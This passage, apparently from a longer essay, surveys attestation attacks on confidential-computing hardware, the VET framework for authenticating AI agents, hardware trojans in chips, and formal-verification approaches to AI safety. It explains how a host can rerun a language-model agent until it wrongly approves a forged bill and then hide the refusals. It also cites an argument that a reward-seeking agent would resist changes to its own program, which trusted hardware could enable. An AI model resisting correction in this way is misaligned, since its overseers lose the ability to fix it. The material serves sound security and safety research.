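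De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked the tables that control access to memory in TDX. Intel's firmware wrote the correct entries, but the memory kept old ones that the attacker had prepared. A proof that the firmware was correct wouldn't have helped, because it would have assumed that memory stores what is written to it. The attack gave access to a victim's data and let a rogue virtual machine produce a valid attestation report with another program's measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack of this kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. An optional TDX mode with stronger checks protects the victim's data but doesn't prevent the forged report.

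Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by pointing to the limits they had already published. Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption doesn't protect against physical attackers who alter or replay data, and that it doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It recommends the stronger mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigation for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Schneier is unimpressed by the defence that the attacks need physical access, because "that’s exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

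The makers stated the exclusion in advance, Intel as early as 2021. But many customers use the hardware because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues give the example of BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX to keep its operators from cheating. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from them without detection.

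A stolen attestation key is especially harmful because it works on other machines. Chuang and colleagues could use one to sign a false report for any computer. An owner who accepts every genuine Intel chip therefore depends on the key in the least protected one staying secret. She can reduce this risk by accepting only particular chips known to be in guarded buildings. Several blockchain projects are adopting location checks, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes one for protected virtual machines. These checks are sensible, but they mean trusting the cloud company's guards and technicians again, so M now includes a premise about who can enter the room where the machine is kept.

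Guards don't stop attacks that need only software. AMD's products have had several in 2026:

- *Fabricked* lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware explains that it works through the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's own design treats as untrusted.
- *Mior* (2026), from September, achieves similar effects by another route.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the extraction of the secret from which an older AMD processor, EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys.
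- *SKYFALL* leaks data from protected virtual machines through the processor's cache.

Chipmakers treat attacks like these as flaws to fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for instance, lists fixes for a flaw that lets a privileged attacker redirect memory traffic on some recent processors. An owner can require the fixed firmware because the attestation report includes the firmware version. That check provides little assurance if the machine's attestation secret has already leaked.

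### AI models on attested hardware

Companies already use attestation for language models. In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for a phone. The company publishes its server software in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers attested to be running a version from that log can read it. Apple therefore can't secretly send one customer's requests to a special version, because the phone would not send them.

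Apple is both the host and the chip maker, so it fills two of Schneier's three roles. Attestation gives customers good evidence about which software Apple runs, if Apple builds its hardware honestly. Apple tries to show that it does by photographing the components in detail before sealing each server and having an outside observer monitor the process.

NVIDIA sells graphics processors that sign their own attestation reports. A protected virtual machine on the main processor checks the graphics processor's report and then exchanges encrypted data with it. An owner can run a large model this way with little loss of speed, but she needs both reports to be true and to come from the same computer. Chuang and colleagues broke TDX's attestation and then presented an NVIDIA report from a different machine as their own. Their AI service passed the check while running without any protection.

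### VET, and agents that use somebody else's model

Many agents use a language model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The host runs only a small program that sends requests to the model and acts on the replies. The host can alter the requests, invent replies or pretend to be the agent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

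In VET, each agent has an Agent Identity Document that lists its language model and every tool it may use, along with how to verify each one. For the bill-paying agent, the document might name a particular Claude model, the hash of the code that turns a bill into a request, and the bank's payment service. The agent's identity is a hash of the whole document, so changing the model or any tool creates a different agent.

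An output m counts as authentic if

there is a valid run of the agent in which m appears, either as a reply or as a request to a tool.

The host attaches a proof for each step. Grigor and colleagues sketch a theorem that the proof for the whole agent is sound if the proofs for all its components are. The theorem covers only attackers who are too weak to break any of the components' proof systems, so the weakest of these systems limits the guarantee for the whole agent.

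VET supports three main kinds of proof:

- **Trusted hardware.** The component runs in a trusted execution environment, or a protected proxy forwards the messages between the host and an outside service and attests to them.
- **Succinct proofs.** These avoid trusting a chip's maker, but Grigor and colleagues consider them practical only for small tools.
- **Web Proofs.** An independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and the service, so that the host can't complete it alone. The notary never sees the messages. Afterwards it signs a short commitment to them, and the host can reveal the relevant parts and keep its passwords hidden.

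They also consider having a committee repeat the computation, but reject this for most language models because of the cost. Web Proofs suit models from outside companies because the company doesn't have to change anything. However, Web Proofs rely on the notary being honest and the company actually running the model it advertises.

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for short messages to five models:

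| Model | Direct call | With a protected proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05 × | 1.51 × | 3.35 × |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09 × | 1.37 × | 3.67 × |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02 × | 1.16 × | 1.93 × |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00 × | 1.77 × | 7.89 × |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18 × | 1.77 × | 6.70 × |

The paper describes the overhead of Web Proofs as typically below three times, but by the 32nd message only one model in its table is below that, because each request repeats the conversation so far. The average over a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5 is about 2.4 times. An agent that pays bills could easily wait the extra few seconds, and summarising old messages would shorten the delay.

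To test the framework, Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which fetches market prices through a protected proxy and uses Web Proofs to authenticate trading decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's replies also went through the proxy. They chose the proxy for prices because prices are public, so a leak would do no harm. This choice looks weaker since the attacks on attestation keys, because a host with a stolen key could forge the prices and the agent would then base its authenticated decisions on false data.

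### Authentic outputs from a host that chooses among them

VET's definition requires only that a valid run exists, and the host can produce as many runs as it likes. Suppose the language model wrongly approves a certain forged bill 1 per cent of the time. If the host asks 100 times, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The host can show the bank one approval and hide the agent's refusals from other attempts. Every proof is valid, and the agent did approve the bill. VET also doesn't guarantee freshness, so the host can reuse an old approval. The bank can prevent reuse by numbering payments and issuing a new challenge for each one. To stop the host from hiding refusals, the bank would have to make it commit to a single attempt, for instance by requiring a trusted counter to record each request before the model answers.

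Grigor and colleagues say that VET achieves host-independent authentication, and they leave host-independent autonomy to future work. Autonomy would require that a verifier can authenticate every output it sees, and that the host can't significantly influence the agent's decisions through secret means such as delays, suppression or side channels. No system described here comes close. Even a perfect trusted execution environment leaves the host in control of when the agent runs and which messages reach it.

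### Correcting an agent that its host cannot alter

Protecting an agent from changes by a hostile host also keeps an honest host from repairing it. Suppose the agent misreads a common type of invoice and pays the wrong company. Fixing the program changes its measurement, so the corrected agent can't decrypt the old one's records, and the bank refuses its orders. This obstacle to repair is a nuisance when the agent pays bills, but it could be dangerous if a capable agent had bad aims. Ring and Orseau argued that an ideal reward-seeking agent would try to keep its own program unchanged, and trusted hardware would do that for it.

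One reply is that the host can still switch the agent off. This is true of all the hardware described above, and VET explicitly does not guarantee that outputs will arrive. An honest host can therefore stop a faulty agent, though a hostile host can use the same power to stop the rent from being paid.

Relying on the host to switch an agent off works less well when the agent has several hosts. If four machines run the agent and the banks require signatures from three of them, at least two hosts have to act together to stop it. Grigor and colleagues see promise in agents that run entirely on a blockchain, where a great many hosts might have to agree to stop one. Switching an agent off also doesn't correct it, and may destroy records that only that version of the program could read.

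The owner can keep the power to correct the agent without giving it to the host. She can write the agent so that it transfers its records to any new version signed with an update key that she keeps at home. The proof of the spending limit must then also assume that nobody steals this key, because a thief could install a version with no limit. She can also have the bank authorize the agent's payments for only one day at a time. If she stops renewing the authorization, by the next day no copy of the agent can spend her money, whoever is running it. An agent that manages a community's funds has no single owner to hold the key, so before starting it the members have to decide who may correct it.

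## Changing the platform to fit the proof

The methods so far are ways to work out what an agent can still guarantee on a platform that somebody else has chosen. An owner who can choose the platform can instead build one simple enough to understand. Chlipala favours this approach and would apply it well beyond computers.

### Making the world easier to reason about

Chlipala takes the digital circuit as his model. The voltage on a wire can take any value in a range, and heat or interference can shift it. If the bill-paying agent stored its total as a single voltage, with a hundredth of a volt for each euro, 90 euros would be 0.90 volts, and a disturbance of 0.05 volts could lower the total to 85 euros. A digital memory instead uses seven wires, each close to either 0 volts or 1 volt, and treats anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. The same disturbance doesn't change any digit, and the next component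 outputs a clean 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up.

Engineers build digital circuits to use only two of the many values a wire could carry, so anyone designing an adding circuit can reason about zeros and ones and ignore the voltages. Disturbances large enough to flip a digit still happen, but rarely.

Chlipala wants to do something similar for the environments where AI agents work. He would alternate between learning a better model of the world and changing the world so that a simpler model describes it, whereas the usual response to a hard problem is to improve the AI. Web services have already changed in this way. Programs once had to interpret pages laid out for people, but many services now also offer an interface for programs, which don't need to understand language or layout to use it. He suggests that autonomous vehicles could run in something more like subway tunnels than open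 roads, and that agents needn't use English with one another.

The bill-paying agent would be easier to verify too if companies sent the payee, the amount and a signature in fixed positions. A few lines of code could then read the bill, and the owner could verify those lines along with the rest of the agent. If bills arrive as PDFs, the agent may need a language model to find the amount, and nobody can prove much about what the model will find.

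For larger systems Chlipala gives a recipe:

1. Find a part of the economy where machines can make all the decisions.
2. Design that region and its agents together, so that the agents can understand it as cheaply as possible.
3. Write a careful promise about what the region will deliver to the world outside.

His main example is a factory with nobody inside. Its machines wouldn't need to understand speech or avoid human workers, and might not even need vision, because goods would move along fixed paths with easily detected markers. The guarantee at the factory wall would still be hard to write, because it has to describe the product and enough physics to rule out, for example, toxic fumes escaping through the walls. But people outside could ignore how work is divided inside the factory, much as the intermediate specifications drop out of the proof of a verified stack.

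This concentrates the difficulty at the boundary, which helps only if the boundary is much simpler than what it encloses. That seems plausible for a factory that makes one kind of screw, but much less so for a hospital, where the people the promise concerns are inside the boundary.

### Chlipala's answer to the platform objection

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* said the next post would address the objection about uncertain and adversarial platforms, and the next post proposes these regions. That post says the following three will explain why specifications should be manageable to write. The first of those, *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, covers attacks on software running on a machine that its proof describes correctly. The redesigned regions are therefore his answer to the objection.

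Chlipala accepts that certainty about a physical system is impossible, and recommends engineering the platform until disturbances are rare enough to ignore. This is a good answer to the problem of uncertain platforms, and computer hardware shows that it can work.

His answer about adversarial platforms is much less developed. He concedes that a saboteur who heats the processor with a hair dryer until bits flip can invalidate every theorem. He also expects rival agents to try to sabotage one another, and doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely. He would build the regions anyway, just as people trade across borders even though conflicts sometimes violate their property rights. During an attack, agents might have to go back to methods such as deep learning, which are harder to check.

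None of this gives a guarantee to an agent that is already on a hostile host. The practical advice is to avoid such hosts and to have a region of one's own. An agent's owner who rents a server can't redesign it. She could buy a machine instead, but then she has to trust whoever designed and made it.

### Checking chips from an untrusted supplier

Governments may face a severe version of this problem. If two rival countries agree to limit what their largest AI systems may do, each may want the other's AI chips to report what they have been running. Inspectors would then rely on chips that a rival operates and may also have made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how inspectors could come to trust such chips.

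| Method | What it can show | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Reviewers have found no flaw or backdoor in the published design | The maker reveals trade secrets, and the review takes expert time | A chip that differs from its published design |
| Physical inspection of a sample | The inspected chips match the design | Each inspected chip is lost, and the equipment is expensive | Altered chips outside the sample, and changes that the images don't reveal |
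| Secure boot | The chip starts only with approved system software | Little, if the chip already has a sound version | Faults in the hardware, and malicious firmware that vouches for itself |
| Tamper evidence | Nobody has interfered with the chip since the last inspection | Seals or cameras, and repeated visits | Changes made before installation, and damage done before the next visit |

Open designs matter most when inspectors distrust the designer as well as the factory, because they must then check the design itself for backdoors. Even a sound security component could be a decoy that the maker has not properly connected to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues think disclosure may harm makers less than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken many of the secrets of leading AI chips.

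To inspect a chip physically, engineers remove its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. They compare the photographs with the published layout, then check that the layout implements the published circuit. A modern chip can have 100 layers. To save time, inspectors can strip many copies at once, each down to a different layer, but this destroys more chips.

They can inspect only a sample this way. If the supplier has altered a fraction q of the chips and the inspectors choose n at random, the chance that they choose no altered chip is about

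(1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips in a large batch are bad, a sample of 300 misses them all about 5 per cent of the time. If only 10 chips in 10,000 are bad, a sample of the same size misses them all about 74 per cent of the time. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry, the factory that makes the chips, may therefore alter only part of a batch. The foundry needn't keep track of which chips it altered, because the attack can start automatically in all of them.

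The inspectors also have to recognise an altered chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four chips with a total of 3.4 million cells (small standard circuits). They couldn't alter finished chips, so one team changed the design files in 40 places and a second team looked for mismatches without knowing where the changes were. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the second team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms. All three misses were among the six cells replaced on the chip with the finest features, 28 nanometres. Photographing one chip took between 23 and 53 hours.

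The researchers hoped that better images would catch the rest, but these may not be enough. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) combined images of up to 50 copies of each type of cell to remove noise, and still found pairs of cells that looked the same but had different functions. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs. In a typical pair, one cell passes on its input unchanged, while the other turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

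They then put such a backdoor into the design of Ibex, one of the small processors whose leakage contracts researchers have verified. After they swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre version, the circuit that checks whether a program may perform a restricted operation always allowed it. They tested the altered design in simulation and did not manufacture it. On a chip like this, another program could overwrite the bill-paying agent's total, even though any proof about the original Ibex design would remain valid.

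Dorschel and colleagues recommend a defence in Chlipala's spirit. Designers can make the chip easier to inspect by working out in advance which cells look alike and leaving them out, with little loss of speed or increase in area. This doesn't stop a foundry that changes the chemical treatment of the silicon instead of swapping cells. Inspectors might detect that with more specialised imaging, but using it on a whole chip would be expensive.

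Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The chip's vendor usually approves the software, so inspectors who distrust the vendor must first replace its keys. Only the hardware can check the first piece of firmware, and a malicious version can hide its own changes, as Thompson's compiler did. Baker and colleagues suggest physically examining the small memory that holds this firmware. They also report that Apple, NVIDIA and SpaceX have had failures in their versions of secure boot.

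Circuits and firmware in read-only memory can't be updated, so fixing a flaw in either may mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, and its sales have grown a great deal since.

Partly for these reasons, they also propose leaving the AI chips alone and monitoring them with separate devices, such as taps on the network cables. The inspectors could buy these devices from suppliers they trust, and compare results from several suppliers in case one has planted a backdoor. A bank that adds a small spending limiter to a complicated agent uses the same idea. For an owner with limited money, checking a small device between the agent and the bank is far more realistic than checking the processors that run a language model.

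### How much of the physical world a proof can cover

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is much more ambitious. It proposes that powerful AI systems come with proofs that they meet requirements specified by people, and argues that no other path guarantees control. The proposal includes "provably compliant hardware", with sensors that are certain to detect tampering and erase the secret keys. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that AI itself would soon make this much verification feasible. That expectation looks stronger now that AI agents have written most of the proof of an operating system.

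In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a broader framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In this framework, the platform assumption M is part of the world model.

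The world model has to represent ignorance as well as chance. For example, nobody has statistics on whether a particular foundry has planted a backdoor, so the model can give the probability as a range, say from 0 to 1 per cent. As with uncertain fault rates, the verifier must use the worst value in the range.

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough world models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson points out that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test programs on random inputs, shares the doubt about modelling the physical world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,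 Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes several levels. A property is something that should always or never be true, a specification might ensure that property, and a running system is a further step removed from the property. A proof that connects two of these levels doesn't automatically extend to the next.

Omohundro replies that people have read the claim backwards. The claim is that if a system really does guarantee a property, there is a proof that it does, and making that proof explicit has many benefits where it is practical. This doesn't mean that formal methods can guarantee every safety property somebody might want.

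Gödel's completeness theorem gives a precise version of this claim. If a statement in first-order logic is true in every situation that a set of axioms allows, it has a proof from those axioms. So if somebody can write down the relevant physics as first-order axioms, and those axioms rule out overspending by the agent, then a proof of the spending limit exists. Dickson could accept this and still deny that anyone can write down the axioms, so the reply corrects a misreading but does not answer the main objection.

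Quinn Dougherty takes a more modest position in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, comparing proof to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a stack of slices can still block most attacks if the holes are in different places. Dougherty thinks earlier position papers caused problems by presenting proof as more than just one of the slices.

The largest practical test of these ideas is a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its original aims were close to Dalrymple's framework: to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) gives two reasons why the programme changed course. AI has advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to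 tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA's revised plan still includes modelling physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains, using models that represent both ignorance and chance. Ink & Switch, a research lab working on the programme, has modelled an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a chip factory with an extended kind of Petri net. An ordinary Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. In a net for the bill-paying agent, one place could start the day with 100 tokens, one for each unspent euro. Each payment would move tokens to a second place, and a transition at midnight would move them back, so the second place would never hold more than 100. The extended version adds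 random events and continuous change. Ink & Switch's models show that one notation can describe very different systems, but not that the descriptions are accurate enough for a safety proof.

Ammann also plans for models that turn out to be wrong. Monitors would compare new observations with the model while the system runs and alert people to any mismatch. Dougherty holds a similar view.

### A sealed machine that pays bills

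The simplest machine on which the owner could run her agent has one small processor with an open design and no look-alike cells. It runs only the agent. The running total is in permanent memory inside a sealed box, along with the key that signs payment orders, and sensors erase the key if anybody opens the box. Bills arrive in a fixed format. The bank sends signed dates on request and refuses any order dated for another day. The host supplies only electricity and a network connection.

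Existing methods could prove everything from the circuit design up to the spending limit. M then consists of four claims:

1. The chip matches its design.
2. Its circuits and memory work as the design assumes.
3. Nobody can read the key or change the memory without setting off the sensors.
4. The key doesn't leak in some other way, for example through the amount of power the machine draws.

Dickson's objection has little force against the second claim, and Tegmark and Omohundro have the better argument there. The spending limit concerns orders signed with one key, so the proof requires no chemistry or biology, and only as much physics as engineers already use to make chips reliable.

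The first claim shows why a model needs to represent ignorance. Suppose the owner belongs to a group that buys 10,000 chips, inspects 300 at random and finds nothing wrong. If the images would reveal any alteration, the group can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the chips are bad. If that is right, a chip the owner picks at random has up to a 1 per cent chance of being bad. With a one in a million chance of an accidental fault, her bound on the chance of overspending is 1.0001 per cent, nearly all of it from ignorance about the supplier. To reduce the bound to about 0.1 per cent, the group would have to inspect, and so destroy, roughly 2,600 chips. At 23 hours per chip, that would take one microscope nearly seven years.

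Dickson's objection is strongest against the third claim. A proof can show that the machine erases the key whenever a sensor fires, but not that a sensor fires for every possible way into the box. Designers can plan for drilling and X-rays, but a thief might instead freeze the box, because cold memory chips keep their contents longer after losing power. A temperature sensor would detect this, but nobody has a complete list of attacks, so designers can prove only that the box resists the attacks they have listed.

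A thief who gets the key can sign orders for any amount. If the bank also enforces the 100-euro limit on its own computer, the thief can take at most 100 euros a day until the owner notices. This rule reduces the possible loss more than another sensor would, which supports Dougherty's case for several layers.

The owner might also want a guarantee that she pays only for the electricity she has used. A signature on a bill shows that the company's key signed it, but not that the meter was right. Chlipala's approach would extend the region by putting the meter in a sealed box too. The proof would then need claims about the wiring, including whether a neighbour has connected a cable to it. For a powerful AI system that must avoid harming people, most of the important claims would be about people and their surroundings. Nobody has shown how to state those claims precisely enough for a proof, so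 the sceptics are right about such guarantees for now.
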